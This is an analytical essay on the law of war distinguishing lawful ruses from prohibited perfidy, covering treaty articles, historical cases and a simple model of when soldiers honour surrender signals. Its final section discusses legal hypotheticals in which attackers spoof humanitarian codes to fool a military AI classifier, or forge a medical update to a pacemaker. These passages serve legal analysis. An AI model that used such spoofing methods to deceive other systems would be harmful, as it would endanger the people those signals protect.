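# Ruses of War, Perfidy and Deception by AI Agents

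## What separates a ruse of war from perfidy?

The law of war allows ruses, which are deceptions such as hiding guns, building fake tanks out of plywood and feeding false reports to the enemy's scouts. It forbids perfidy, which is deception that exploits the enemy's respect for the law itself. A soldier commits perfidy if, for example, he pretends to surrender and then shoots the men who come forward to take him prisoner.

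"Ruse of war" and "perfidy" are terms from international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians. In 1977 governments supplemented them with Additional Protocol I, a treaty on international conflicts whose Articles 37 to 39 contain most of the modern law on deception. The drafters had in mind people deceiving other people. Computers can now send false signals, receive them or do both, and experts on cyber warfare disagree about whether deceiving a machine can count as perfidy.

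### The four parts of perfidy

Article 37 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes it illegal to "kill, injure or capture an adversary by resort to perfidy". It defines perfidy as acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary" so that he believes IHL protects him or obliges him to protect someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence".

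The definition of perfidy is wider than the ban, because the law prohibits perfidy only as the means to a particular result, as Price stresses in a 2020 *Harvard National Security Journal* article on perfidy in cyberspace. A deception therefore has to meet four conditions before Article 37 forbids it. CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists much the same four in *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an entry in its online guide to cyber law.

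Perfidy first requires that the deceiver invite the enemy's confidence, not just stay out of sight. A soldier may use camouflage to become almost invisible against a wood or a row of houses, Price notes, but he may not pass himself off as a civilian and hide in a crowd. Both methods keep the enemy from spotting a soldier, but by posing as a civilian he also invites the enemy to believe that he must not be shot.

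The confidence must also concern legal protection. IHL gives certain people and things a protected status that bars attack on them, and the deceiver has to fake that status. The victim may falsely believe either that he is protected or that he must protect someone else. An officer who walks out to meet a party under a white flag believes he is safe, while a rifleman who holds his fire at the sight of a wounded man believes he owes the man protection. CCDCOE adds that the protection must come from IHL, so a moral duty or a rule from another body of law is not enough. For example, a commander who breaks his word to an enemy officer about a private debt does not commit perfidy, even though he has acted wrongly. The protection need not come from a treaty. Article 2, in lagen.nu's *Additional Protocol (I) to the Geneva Conventions, 1977* (1977), defines "rules of international law applicable in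 armed conflict" to include generally recognised principles as well as the agreements that bind the warring parties.

Intent to betray separates perfidy from a change of mind. A soldier might surrender sincerely, then grab a rifle ten minutes later because his captors have looked away. He loses his protection at that moment, since Article 41 protects a person who surrenders only while he abstains from hostile acts. But on the wording of Article 37 he has not committed perfidy, because he did not intend to betray his captors' confidence when he invited it.

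Finally, the deception must cause someone on the enemy side to be killed, injured or, under Article 37, captured. The victim need not be the person deceived. Price takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement by international experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy that it will surrender at a given place some days later, then ambushes the troops who arrive. The troops need not have heard of the email, as long as it deceived someone with the authority to send them.

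Damage to property is not enough to make a deception perfidious. A saboteur who poses as a medic to get past the guards of a fuel depot and blows up the empty tanks falls outside the perfidy ban as most authorities read it. Article 37 also does not cover an ambusher who feigns protected status but misses his target. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn (2023), a law professor and former U.S. Army lawyer, argues that a ban that depends on results does too little to deter fighters from feigning protected status, and he wants the law to recognise the attempt as a violation in its own right. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, an older U.S. Army training text, the ICRC could not gain support for an absolute ban when the rule was drafted. *Law-of-War Perfidy* argues more broadly that states have narrowed the prohibition until it no longer safeguards a minimum of good faith between enemies.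 Both Corn and *Law-of-War Perfidy* argue for changing the law and accept that it is currently this narrow.

### The treaty's own examples

Article 37 gives four examples of perfidy. Each one imitates a protection that some other rule grants.

The first example of perfidy is feigning surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Envoys under a flag of truce are protected by custom, the practice that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, an annex to his account of a large ICRC study, includes the rule that these envoys are inviolable.

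Feigning wounds or sickness is another example of perfidy. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* describes a combatant who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help.

Of the examples of perfidy, feigning civilian status causes the most difficulty, because civilians wear no sign. Article 51 protects them because they are civilians, unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and during a military operation preparatory to one. As a concession to guerrilla warfare, it allows an armed combatant who cannot do so because of the nature of the fighting to keep his status if he carries his weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack. Article 44 expressly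 states that a fighter in ordinary clothes who meets those conditions does not commit perfidy.

The last example is feigning protected status by using the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of a state outside the conflict. The list is not exhaustive. The ICRC's glossary adds misuse of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, and Case Matrix Network, an online service on international criminal law, quotes a commentary that adds a feigned cease-fire.

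The four examples of ruses are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. They too create false beliefs about where the guns are, how many there are and what the other side will do next, but not about whom the enemy is allowed to attack. The medium makes no difference. A false broadcast about the date of an offensive is a ruse, but a false broadcast that a column of trucks is carrying the wounded, made so that the trucks can drive up and open fire, is perfidy once someone is hit.

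Article 37 defines ruses by exclusion. A ruse is an act meant to mislead an adversary, or to make him act recklessly, that breaks no rule of IHL and does not invite confidence in legal protection. Any deception within those limits is lawful. Price sees a practical reason for this approach. The older law used only the word "treachery", and without a fixed test for that word the boundary would depend on each side's sense of fair play, which nobody could enforce. The definition also means that anyone who calls a deception unlawful has to name the rule it breaks, so a technique that no drafter foresaw in 1977 starts out as a permitted ruse.

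### Emblems, flags and uniforms

The perfidy ban is only one of the rules that a ruse must not break. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross, its equivalent emblems, and other signs or signals provided for by the Conventions or the Protocol. It also forbids deliberate misuse of other internationally recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce and the emblem for cultural property, and any use of the United Nations emblem that the organisation has not authorised. Unlike Article 37, Article 38 does not require a death, an injury or a capture. Price calls the prohibition absolute because the improper use is itself the violation, even if it fools nobody and hurts nobody. Its scope is less clear on computer networks. The *Tallinn Manual* experts split over whether faking an ICRC email address, without displaying the emblem, breaks the rule.

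Some neighbouring provisions also apply whether or not anyone comes to harm. Under Article 28, for example, the parties may not use medical aircraft to seek any military advantage or to collect or transmit intelligence.

Article 39 treats neutral and enemy uniforms differently. In an armed conflict, nobody may use the flags, insignia or uniforms of a state outside the war. The ban on enemy uniforms applies during attacks and when the wearer means to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". The article does not change the rules on espionage or on the use of flags at sea.

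Wearing the enemy's uniform is not necessarily perfidy. A soldier who holds his fire at someone in his own side's uniform does so because he takes the man for a comrade, not because he thinks IHL protects him. Case Matrix Network cites a commentator who reasons along these lines, but notes that opinion remains unsettled. The Lieber Code, which the United States issued to its troops during the Civil War, took a harsher view, describing the use of the enemy's flag to deceive him in battle as an act of perfidy.

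The best-known trial on the subject settled little. Before the Battle of the Bulge in 1944, Colonel Otto Skorzeny sent German commandos through the American lines in American uniforms to seize bridges and road junctions. A U.S. military court later tried him and nine of his men and acquitted them all without giving reasons. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* explains the acquittals using notes prepared by the War Crimes Commission. There was no evidence at trial that Germans fighting in American uniforms had killed or wounded anyone, and the U.S. field rules of 1940 allowed troops to wear enemy uniforms as a ruse if they took them off before opening fire. Article 39 is stricter. Under its wording, the infiltration alone would be a violation because the commandos wore the uniforms to favour a military operation. Case Matrix Network also cites the ICRC's commentary for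 the view that the ban applies even while an attack is being prepared.

### Where the sources of law differ

Additional Protocol I does not bind every state, and it is not the only source of these rules. The Hague Regulations of 1907 are the oldest of the relevant treaties still in use. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made treacherous killing and wounding a crime for which the court can try individuals.

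| Source | Forbidden result | Type of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations, Article 23(b) | Killing or wounding "treacherously" members of the hostile nation or army | International |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 37 | Killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy | International |
| Customary Rule 65, in the ICRC study | Killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy | Both |
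| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(xi) | Killing or wounding treacherously members of the hostile nation or army | International |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(e)(ix) | Killing or wounding treacherously a "combatant adversary" | Non-international |

The Hague wording does not define treachery, which makes it broader as well as vaguer. Writers before 1977 counted hiring assassins and putting a bounty on an enemy's head as treachery, although neither involves a false claim to legal protection. Price thinks Article 37 has not entirely displaced the Hague rule, so a killing could be treacherous under the Hague rule without being perfidious under Article 37.

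The sources disagree more sharply about capturing an enemy by perfidy. Article 37 and Rule 65 forbid it, but the Hague Regulations and the Rome Statute do not mention it. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, though the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* accepts that killing or wounding by perfidy is unlawful. The manual also states that inviting the enemy's confidence in legal protection "may not be prohibited" when the aim is to capture him. CCDCOE contrasts this with the ICRC's position and treats the customary rule on capture as uncertain. The American position is not altogether consistent, since Price points out that the perfidy offence U.S. military commissions can try includes using a person's misplaced confidence to capture him.

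The category of criminal perfidy is narrower still. Only some perfidy is a grave breach of Additional Protocol I, a violation whose suspects states must prosecute or hand over for trial. Jackson reads the provision as covering wilful misuse of protective emblems that causes death or serious injury. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Perfidy* also lists the perfidious use of protective signs as a war crime under the Rome Statute. Case Matrix Network reports no case law from any international court on the Statute's crime of treacherous killing in international conflicts, so the crime's outer limits are still discussed only in commentary.

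Most of these treaties apply to wars between states. Additional Protocol I also covers wars in which peoples fight colonial domination, alien occupation or racist regimes, but not ordinary civil wars. Few treaty rules on deception apply to civil wars. Additional Protocol II, the companion treaty on internal conflicts, forbids improper use of the red cross and related emblems but has no article on perfidy. Its draft included a rule permitting ruses, but negotiators removed it at the last moment to shorten the text, according to the ICRC study's *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012).

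Customary law fills much of the gap. Henckaerts lists Rule 57, which permits ruses that break no rule of IHL, and Rule 65 on perfidy as binding in both international and non-international conflicts. He also lists as binding in both the rules against misusing the white flag, the Geneva emblems, the United Nations emblem and other recognised emblems, and Rule 64, which forbids concluding a truce in order to attack an enemy who relies on it. He claims only that the rules on enemy and neutral uniforms "arguably" extend to civil wars.

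The customary ban on perfidy in civil wars has some judicial support. In its 1995 *Tadić* decision, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal listed the prohibition of perfidy among the customary rules that had developed for internal conflicts, citing a ruling by Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations. Jackson, who advised the U.S. Army on the law of war, also wants the rule to apply, and cites modern cases such as the ambulance bomb that Iraqi insurgents drove into a police station in Diyala province in January 2011, killing five people and wounding seventy-six. Yet he admits to finding little or no evidence that anyone had prosecuted perfidy under international law in a civil war, and he derives the rule largely from the general protections in Additional Protocol II. The Rome Statute gives the ban a firmer basis, at least for killing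 or wounding an enemy fighter. The ban on perfidious capture in civil wars rests on Rule 65 alone, and the United States doubts that part of the rule.

### Five cases

A painted dummy tank is a lawful ruse because it leads an enemy aircrew to believe they have found a target, rather than someone entitled to protection. Painting a red cross on the dummy to keep aircraft away from real guns beside it would violate Article 38, even if nobody was hurt.

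An operator who imitates an enemy commander's voice and tells a battalion to withdraw is using a ruse. The order is misinformation, and it does not mislead the battalion about any protection under IHL. Article 39 does not prohibit the order either, since it covers flags, emblems, insignia and uniforms and does not mention voices or call signs. If the operator instead announces a cease-fire so that his own side can attack troops who have left their trenches, he invites confidence in a legal protection, and the deaths that follow make the deception prohibited perfidy.

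In an ambush after a feigned surrender, some soldiers come out with their hands up while others wait behind a wall. When the enemy advances to accept the surrender, the hidden soldiers open fire and kill two of them. All four parts of perfidy are present. Every source in the table forbids this in the type of conflict it covers, and so does the American *Law of War Manual*. If all the shots miss, there is no death or injury, which Article 37 requires, and the ambush falls into the gap that troubles Corn.

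A commander who needs an hour to move his artillery might send a small party forward under a flag of truce with no intention of negotiating. In Price's analysis of a very similar example, the act meets the definition of perfidy but does not violate the ban, because it does not kill or injure anyone. It is still unlawful, because Article 38 forbids deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and customary Rule 58 forbids its improper use in every kind of conflict.

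*Soldiers in civilian clothes who flee without fighting.* A defeated platoon changes into farm clothes and walks through the enemy's lines. The men are feigning civilian status, and the sentries who let them through believe they must protect them as civilians. It is arguable whether merely escaping "betrays" that confidence. Either way, the perfidy ban does not apply, because nobody is killed, injured or captured through the disguise. The men also have not clearly broken their duty to distinguish themselves from civilians, which Article 44 ties to attacks and the preparation of attacks.

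They may still face legal consequences for the disguise if a patrol catches them. Article 44 preserves prisoner-of-war status for a combatant whom the enemy captures while he is neither attacking nor preparing to attack. States outside the Protocol apply the Third Geneva Convention, and lawyers disagree about what it requires, as Corn explains. Some hold that membership of a state's armed forces is enough. Others also require a fixed distinctive sign and openly carried arms, and on their reading the men could lose combatant immunity, which stops a captor from trying enemy soldiers for lawful acts of war. American practice is mixed. The Defense Department's manual suggests that membership is enough, but President George W. Bush denied the Taliban prisoner-of-war status partly because they wore no such sign. If the men gather intelligence on their way through the lines, Article 46 lets the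 enemy treat them as spies. If one of them draws a pistol at the last checkpoint and kills the sentry who has just let him pass, he commits perfidy as Article 37 defines it.

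## Why does the law ban some deceptions and allow others?

The main modern explanation is practical. If soldiers raise a white flag or pretend to be wounded in order to kill, their enemies stop trusting those signs, and people who really need protection lose it. Older writers also argued that some tricks disgrace a soldier, and that enemies who cannot trust each other at all cannot make peace. Each reason implies a slightly different line between ruse and perfidy, and none matches Article 37 exactly.

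### Honour between fighters

Honour is the oldest of these reasons. In *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, Onishi (2023) traces the older offence of treachery to chivalry, the code of medieval knights. Treachery meant any breach of good faith, whether or not it involved a legal protection. In *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, Henderson, den Dulk and colleagues call the modern perfidy rule "one of the last echoes of honor" in war.

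The idea is explicit in the *Lieber Code*, which the jurist Francis Lieber drafted for the Union armies in 1863. Article 15 allows deception unless it breaks good faith that a soldier has pledged or that the law of war presumes. Lieber reasoned that men who fight each other in a public war remain "moral beings, responsible to one another and to God". Article 117 calls it an act of "infamy or fiendishness" to deceive the enemy with protective flags. Honour also had a practical use, because captors relied on it when they released officers on parole. Under the code, a captured officer could go free by promising in writing not to fight again during the war unless the two sides exchanged him, and the penalty for breaking that promise was death.

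Honour explains why soldiers find a feigned surrender disgusting even when it fails, but it helps much less in deciding which tricks to ban, because people disagree about what is honourable. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, writing in 1625, thought nations generally accepted spying as lawful. He attributed some commanders' refusal to use spies to magnanimity and confidence in their own strength. Immanuel Kant, 170 years later, thought spying dishonourable. Grotius's explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to base the ban on honour, because the weaker side has little reason to share a scruple that only the stronger side can act on safely.

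Codes of honour also excluded many people. Corn cites a historical account in which the privileges of open combat belonged to knights, men-at-arms and mercenaries serving a prince. Under Article 82 of the Lieber Code, men who joined raids and then went home to pose as peaceful citizens were to be treated as "highway robbers or pirates" if captured.

Grotius offered a more precise test in *What is Lawful in War*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace. He divided stratagems into negative ones, which hide something, and positive ones, which create a false appearance. He defined a lie, in the strict sense, as a falsehood that injures a right of the listener. He was inclined to think that a public enemy has no right to hear the truth, so a false report to him is not a lie in this sense. But he made an exception for promises and oaths, because a promise gives the other person a new right,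 even if he is an enemy. Elsewhere, he treated a request for a parley as a tacit promise not to use the parley to do harm.

Grotius's test comes close to the modern distinction. A man who raises his hands promises to stop fighting if the enemy stops shooting at him, while an army that sets up a dummy tank makes no promise. The test works less well for feigned civilian status, because a fighter in farm clothes has promised nothing to anyone. The sentry who spares him relies on a general rule about civilians.

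### Leaving a way back to peace

Grotius also had a practical reason for keeping faith with enemies, since without it "we should have no Hopes of Peace". Kant based an argument on this idea in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay in the form of a draft treaty. In one English translation, its sixth preliminary article forbids acts of hostility that would make "mutual confidence in the subsequent peace impossible", such as the use of assassins and poisoners, breach of capitulation and incitement to treason.

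*Kant's Spies* (Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez, 2025) sets out Kant's argument. States have no common court, so they sometimes assert their rights by force, each believing it is in the right. With no judge to settle the dispute, the war can end only if they come to terms, which requires some trust in the enemy's way of thinking. If methods of fighting destroy that trust, the war becomes one of extermination, and the only perpetual peace left is that of a "vast graveyard of the human race". Kant added that states would keep using such methods after the war and ruin the peace as well.

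Lieber reached a similar rule in the orders he wrote for an army. Article 16 of his code rules out perfidy and, in the same sentence, any hostile act that makes the return to peace "unnecessarily difficult". Article 29 describes renewed peace as the ultimate aim of modern war.

The argument is convincing for flags of truce and surrender negotiations. A commander who wants to give up has to tell the enemy somehow, and if nobody believes a white flag, he may have to go on fighting a battle he would rather stop.

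As a general guide to deception, though, Kant's test bans too much. He condemned using spies and, in his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, using subjects to spread false reports. Article 37 lists misinformation as a lawful ruse. States have spied on each other and lied about their plans in most modern wars and still signed peace treaties. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez conclude that Kant's objection applies only to a narrow kind of espionage and that he overlooked how spying can build trust between states. For instance, a government that can see that its neighbour has not mobilised has less reason to strike first.

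Another of Kant's ideas, the publicity principle, explains the distinction better, although he did not apply it to ruses. It condemns a policy if announcing it would make everyone resist and so defeat the state's purpose. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez think that spying fails this test because it depends on secrecy. But the result changes if the test applies to the general policy rather than to each operation. An army can announce that it uses decoys and they will still work, because the enemy still has to work out which tanks are real. If an army announced a policy of feigning surrender, nobody would accept its surrenders, even the sincere ones.

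The modern perfidy ban also does not fully fit the peace argument. Onishi reports that the working group on Article 37 rejected a reference to international law in general, partly because it might have brought in local agreements between the warring parties. Rogier Bartels, a lawyer he cites, therefore doubts that abusing a cease-fire agreement counts as perfidy. Onishi accepts that the drafting records support Bartels, but he warns that some agreements are so closely linked to IHL protections that abusing them may still be perfidy. He gives a false agreement to suspend fighting for humanitarian purposes as an example of perfidy. Other rules cover much of what the perfidy ban may leave out, including customary Rule 64 on truces and a customary duty to conduct non-hostile communications with the enemy in good faith.

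### Protecting people who depend on the signal

The delegates who negotiated Additional Protocol I talked less about chivalry than about whether soldiers would obey the rules. Ireland's delegate argued that much of the Geneva Conventions depended on combatants' willingness to apply them, which depended on each combatant's trust that the other side would apply them honestly. The delegate therefore considered anything that weakened that trust "particularly wicked".

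This is why Article 37 covers only deceptions about legal protection. If an operator imitates an enemy commander on the radio, the enemy learns to distrust radio orders, which hampers only the enemy's own army. If a platoon feigns surrender, the enemy learns to distrust people who surrender, and may shoot the next person who sincerely gives up, even though that person had no part in the trick.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the economist Michael Bacharach studied how people decide whom to trust from signs that impostors can copy. *Deceptive signalling and identity mimicry*, a project description from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses Gambetta's terms. A mimic passes himself off as someone else, the model is the person he imitates, and the dupe is the person he fools. In a feigned surrender, the dupe may die on the spot, but the model, a soldier who really is surrendering,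 suffers afterwards.

The protection argument also explains why the rules on enemy uniforms are separate from the perfidy ban. A soldier who has met enemy commandos wearing his own side's uniform becomes warier of his comrades. This endangers them, but it does not make him less willing to spare civilians or the wounded.

### When does it pay to honour a signal?

Simple arithmetic makes the protection argument more precise. Suppose a soldier sees an enemy with his hands up and must decide whether to hold his fire. Let *p* be the share of such signals that are genuine, *B* the soldier's gain from honouring a genuine signal, and *L* his loss from honouring a false one, with both measured relative to shooting. The gain might include a prisoner to question and one enemy fewer to fight, and the loss might be his life.

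On average, holding fire brings him *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, so an ambush harms him nine times as much as a real surrender benefits him. The threshold is 9/10, so holding fire is worthwhile only if more than 90 per cent of surrenders are genuine. The table shows what happens when 100 people surrender sincerely and a few others pretend to.

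| False surrenders alongside 100 genuine ones | *p* | Average gain from holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | +0.52 |
| 11 | 0.90 | +0.01 |
| 12 | 0.89 | −0.07 |
| 15 | 0.87 | −0.30 |

The first eleven false surrenders harm only the soldiers who fall for them. The twelfth makes accepting any surrender too risky, so a hundred people who sincerely want to surrender can no longer do so safely. The ambushers have little reason to care, because they get all the benefit of the trick while the harm falls on people who surrender later. Their commanders have a reason to stop them, since some of those people will be from their own side.

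Real armies would not switch so suddenly. Soldiers differ in how much risk they will accept, and none of them knows *p*. They guess it from rumours and from what happened to a neighbouring company, so one notorious ambush could affect their guess more than dozens of smooth surrenders.

The model describes incentives, not duties. Past ambushes do not release a soldier from his duty under Article 41 to spare people who surrender. The older law was less strict. Under Lieber's Article 117, deception by protective flags "may be good cause for refusing to respect such flags", and under Article 62, troops known to give no quarter, meaning they took no prisoners, were to receive none. Those provisions permitted the response that the model predicts. Modern law tries to prevent that response because it would punish people who were not responsible for the earlier violations.

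The duty can still lower the threshold. If a soldier expects punishment for shooting a prisoner, or would be ashamed of it, he gains more by sparing an enemy whose surrender is genuine. Raising *B* from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75, and he will then tolerate up to 33 false surrenders for every 100 genuine ones. Precautions also lower the threshold, by reducing *L*. A squad can order enemies to drop their weapons and come forward one at a time while a machine gun covers them. If that cuts *L* from 9 to 3, the threshold is again 0.75. Lieber's code recommended similar caution with flags of truce. Their bearers had no right to insist on being let in, and troops did not have to cease fire when a flag appeared during a battle.

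Soldiers may also be able to check a signal before acting on it. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, models a government that meets people who claim to belong to a favoured group, some of whom are mimics. It can check each person at a cost *d*. It loses *l* for each mimic it lets through, and a mimic has a chance *q* of passing the check. Checking is worthwhile once the share of mimics exceeds *d*/(*l*(1 − *q*)). With a loss of 9 and a perfect check that costs 0.45, the government should start checking when more than 5 per cent of claims are false. If half the mimics can fool the check, the figure rises to 10 per cent.

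Fearon compares the result to bluffing in poker. If mimics become common, the government checks more people and fewer mimics try. If mimics become rare, the government checks less and mimicry rises again. When the government checks some people but not all, the share of mimics settles where checking is barely worthwhile. That share depends on how much the government fears mimics, not on how badly mimics want to pass, so higher stakes for the government lead to less mimicry. Fearon suggests that this may help explain why few people seem to try to pass as members of another group during genocides.

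However, deterrence can fail when checks are unreliable and mimics have little to lose. Someone who expects to die anyway may try to pass even if he is sure to be checked. Soldiers trapped in a bunker who expect no mercy are in much the same position.

Sincere people are also safer in Fearon's model than on a battlefield. The model's government always recognises genuine members of the group, and it can only check people or let them through. A rifleman can also shoot, and he may prefer to if checking means walking towards a bunker. The sincere people inside then lose the protection that checks would have given them.

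### The Pacific War

In the war between the United States and Japan, soldiers blamed false surrenders for their refusal to take prisoners. In August 1942, a few days after U.S. Marines landed on Guadalcanal, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Goettge led a patrol of 25 men to a stretch of coast where he believed Japanese troops wanted to surrender. A prisoner had suggested it, and marines had reported seeing a white flag. Japanese troops killed all but three of the patrol.

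Marines told the story as one of treachery, though it is doubtful that anyone feigned a surrender. The prisoner may have been sincere, and the white flag may have been an ordinary Japanese flag hanging limp with its red disc hidden. Other marines' willingness to take prisoners depended on what they believed about the patrol, so the effect on them was much the same either way. There were also many reports of wounded Japanese soldiers who set off grenades when medics or guards came close.

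Many American veterans recalled that their units took few prisoners, and many of them gave such tricks as the reason. On Iwo Jima in 1945, for example, American forces captured only about 200 of the garrison's roughly 20,000 men during the battle.

There is good evidence that Japanese soldiers sometimes used these deceptions, and that Americans often killed men who tried to surrender and blamed the deceptions for it. The evidence on how much of the killing the deceptions caused is much weaker. The Japanese army taught its men that capture was a disgrace, so the number of prisoners was low partly because few Japanese soldiers tried to surrender. The historian John Dower stresses racial hatred on both sides. News of Japanese cruelty to prisoners also hardened attitudes. Soldiers who had shot prisoners also had a motive to remember the enemy as treacherous.

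These causes could also reinforce each other. If Japanese soldiers expected the Americans to kill them, fewer would surrender sincerely, so a larger share of surrenders would be traps. In the model, 100 genuine surrenders and 11 false ones give a *p* of 0.90. If fear cuts the genuine ones to 50 and the false ones stay at 11, *p* falls to 0.82.

American commanders wanted prisoners for intelligence, so they sometimes offered troops leave for bringing them in, and aircraft dropped leaflets promising good treatment. On Okinawa, a few months after Iwo Jima, more than 7,000 men from the Japanese side became prisoners. These efforts may explain some of the increase, although many of the prisoners were local conscripts and the army's position was hopeless. In the model, such efforts raise *B* and lead to more genuine surrenders.

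Soldiers may keep accepting surrenders after one goes wrong. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, Argentine fire killed a British lieutenant who had gone forward to take what he thought was a surrender. Many accounts blame confusion between Argentine positions rather than a trick. The next day, the British accepted the surrender of the whole garrison, roughly a thousand men.

Systematic studies of this kind of deception are rare. Krakowski notes that most chapters of *Fight, Flight, Mimic*, a collection of research on mimicry by rebels, terrorists and criminals, rely on anecdotes, and that better evidence is hard to get because mimicry is secretive. No study has measured how many false surrenders it takes to change soldiers' behaviour, so the 0.9 threshold is only an illustration.

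### Is the ban too narrow?

The protection argument is hard to reconcile with Article 37's requirement that someone be killed, injured or captured. If an ambusher pretends to surrender and then misses every shot, the soldiers he shot at will distrust the next white flag almost as much as if he had hit someone.

Sean Watts, the law professor who wrote *Law-of-War Perfidy*, makes this kind of criticism. In Onishi's summary, Watts sorts the offence into simple perfidy, which causes none of the results that Article 37 requires; prohibited perfidy, which causes one of them; and grave perfidy, which combines death or serious injury with the misuse of a protective emblem or sign. A fighter who pretends to be a civilian, shows no emblem and kills a sentry has therefore committed prohibited perfidy but not grave perfidy.

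Corn's argument starts from deterrence. Soldiers wear uniforms and carry their weapons openly, which helps the enemy tell them apart from civilians, and in return the law gives them combatant immunity. Corn thinks this incentive fails in two situations. Rebels in a civil war have no immunity to lose, so it gives them no reason to look different from civilians. Regular soldiers may not fear losing theirs, since lawyers disagree about whether it depends on what they wear. That leaves punishment for perfidy as the main deterrent, but a fighter who feigns civilian status escapes it if nobody gets hurt, so Corn wants to ban the attempt too.

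In 1972 the ICRC proposed a broader ban than the one adopted. It covered any unlawful act "betraying an enemy's confidence" and was meant to include moral obligations as well as legal ones. Several states objected that this was too ambiguous, and the final text refers only to legal protection. Price objects to the older word "treachery" for the same reason. Vagueness is a serious problem in war because each army tends to regard its own tricks as clever and the enemy's as treacherous. A court would also struggle to convict a soldier under a standard he could not have known in advance.

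The drafters also wanted to allow a soldier to play dead to save his life. Feigning death or wounds makes enemies more suspicious of real casualties, so if only the protection argument mattered, the law should forbid it. The drafters evidently thought that was too much to ask of a frightened man, and their records show that they wanted the ban to cover only deceivers who meant to kill, injure or capture someone.

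Vagueness is a strong objection to a return to "treachery", but not to Corn's proposal, which would keep Article 37's definition of perfidy and change only the result required for an offence. A soldier who plays dead until the enemy has gone would still commit no offence, because he never intended to attack anyone. A soldier who raises his hands, waits for the enemy to approach, then fires and misses would clearly be guilty.

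An attempt would be harder to prove if the ambusher lost his nerve or his captors disarmed him before he could fire. Prosecutors would have to show that he never meant to surrender, and soldiers who already suspect a trick are poor judges of that. They have also made little use of existing law. An attempt offence would close a gap, but it would do little to deter ambushers unless states began to prosecute those who succeed.

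## Can fooling an enemy's AI system be perfidy?

Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei begin the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) with an imagined case. An AI surveillance system near the front detects a convoy on a contested highway. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like a medical evacuation, and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire, and a second AI system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification. Minutes later the uncrewed vehicles launch loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and cause casualties among the defenders.

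If a sentry had waved the convoy through because he saw red crosses on the trucks, this would be a standard case of perfidy, but no human looked at the convoy. Under Article 37, perfidy requires inviting an adversary's "confidence" and leading him "to believe" something about legal protection. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can do that to a machine.

Another rule on deception, Article 38, forbids misuse of the red cross and other recognised signs. But an AI system may hold fire because of a route, a pattern of radio traffic or a database entry, none of which is clearly a recognised sign. If the perfidy ban does not protect that kind of restraint, perhaps no rule of IHL does.

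### The hacked pacemaker

Specialists in cyber warfare had disagreed about a similar question years earlier. The first edition of the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) includes a case in which attackers write malware that can disturb the rhythm of an enemy commander's pacemaker. The malware falsely authenticates itself as coming from a legitimate medical source, the enemy's network accepts it, and the commander has a heart attack. Most of the experts thought the attackers had broken the perfidy rule by betraying the confidence of the computer system. The others held that confidence "presupposes human involvement", so influencing a machine without affecting what any person perceives falls outside the rule.

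In *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the second edition, the experts remained split. They acted in a personal capacity and the manual is not an official document, so the majority's view is weak evidence of what states accept.

Price sides with the minority and tests his position on three versions of the case. In the first, the pacemaker installs a fake update automatically. In the second, the owner has to approve the update on a smartphone, and approves it because it appears to come from a civilian manufacturer. In the third, the malware changes the settings so that the phone never asks for approval. Price considers only the second version perfidy, although the victim dies in the same way in all three.

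Price admits that this looks arbitrary and calls it the strongest objection to his view. He replies that perfidy is wrong because of the deception, not the death, since the victims were lawful targets. If nobody believed a lie, nobody has a new reason to distrust what the enemy tells them. That reply is not fully convincing, because officers who learned how their colleagues had died would distrust every later update, including genuine ones from the same manufacturer.

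### The case for requiring human trust

Price relies mainly on the words of Article 37. An "adversary" may be a soldier, a unit or a whole army, but not a tank or a computer. The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Nobody can kill or injure an object, and in law, objects are seized, not captured. Computers also have no beliefs. Even if a program could judge who deserves protection, Price argues, the commander would still be legally responsible for that judgement.

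The Rome Statute's Elements of Crimes, which help the International Criminal Court interpret each offence, support him. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xi) Treacherously killing or wounding* says that in international conflicts the accused must have invited the confidence or belief "of one or more persons". For civil wars, it gives the wording as "one or more combatant adversaries". The perfidy offence that American military commissions can try also refers to persons.

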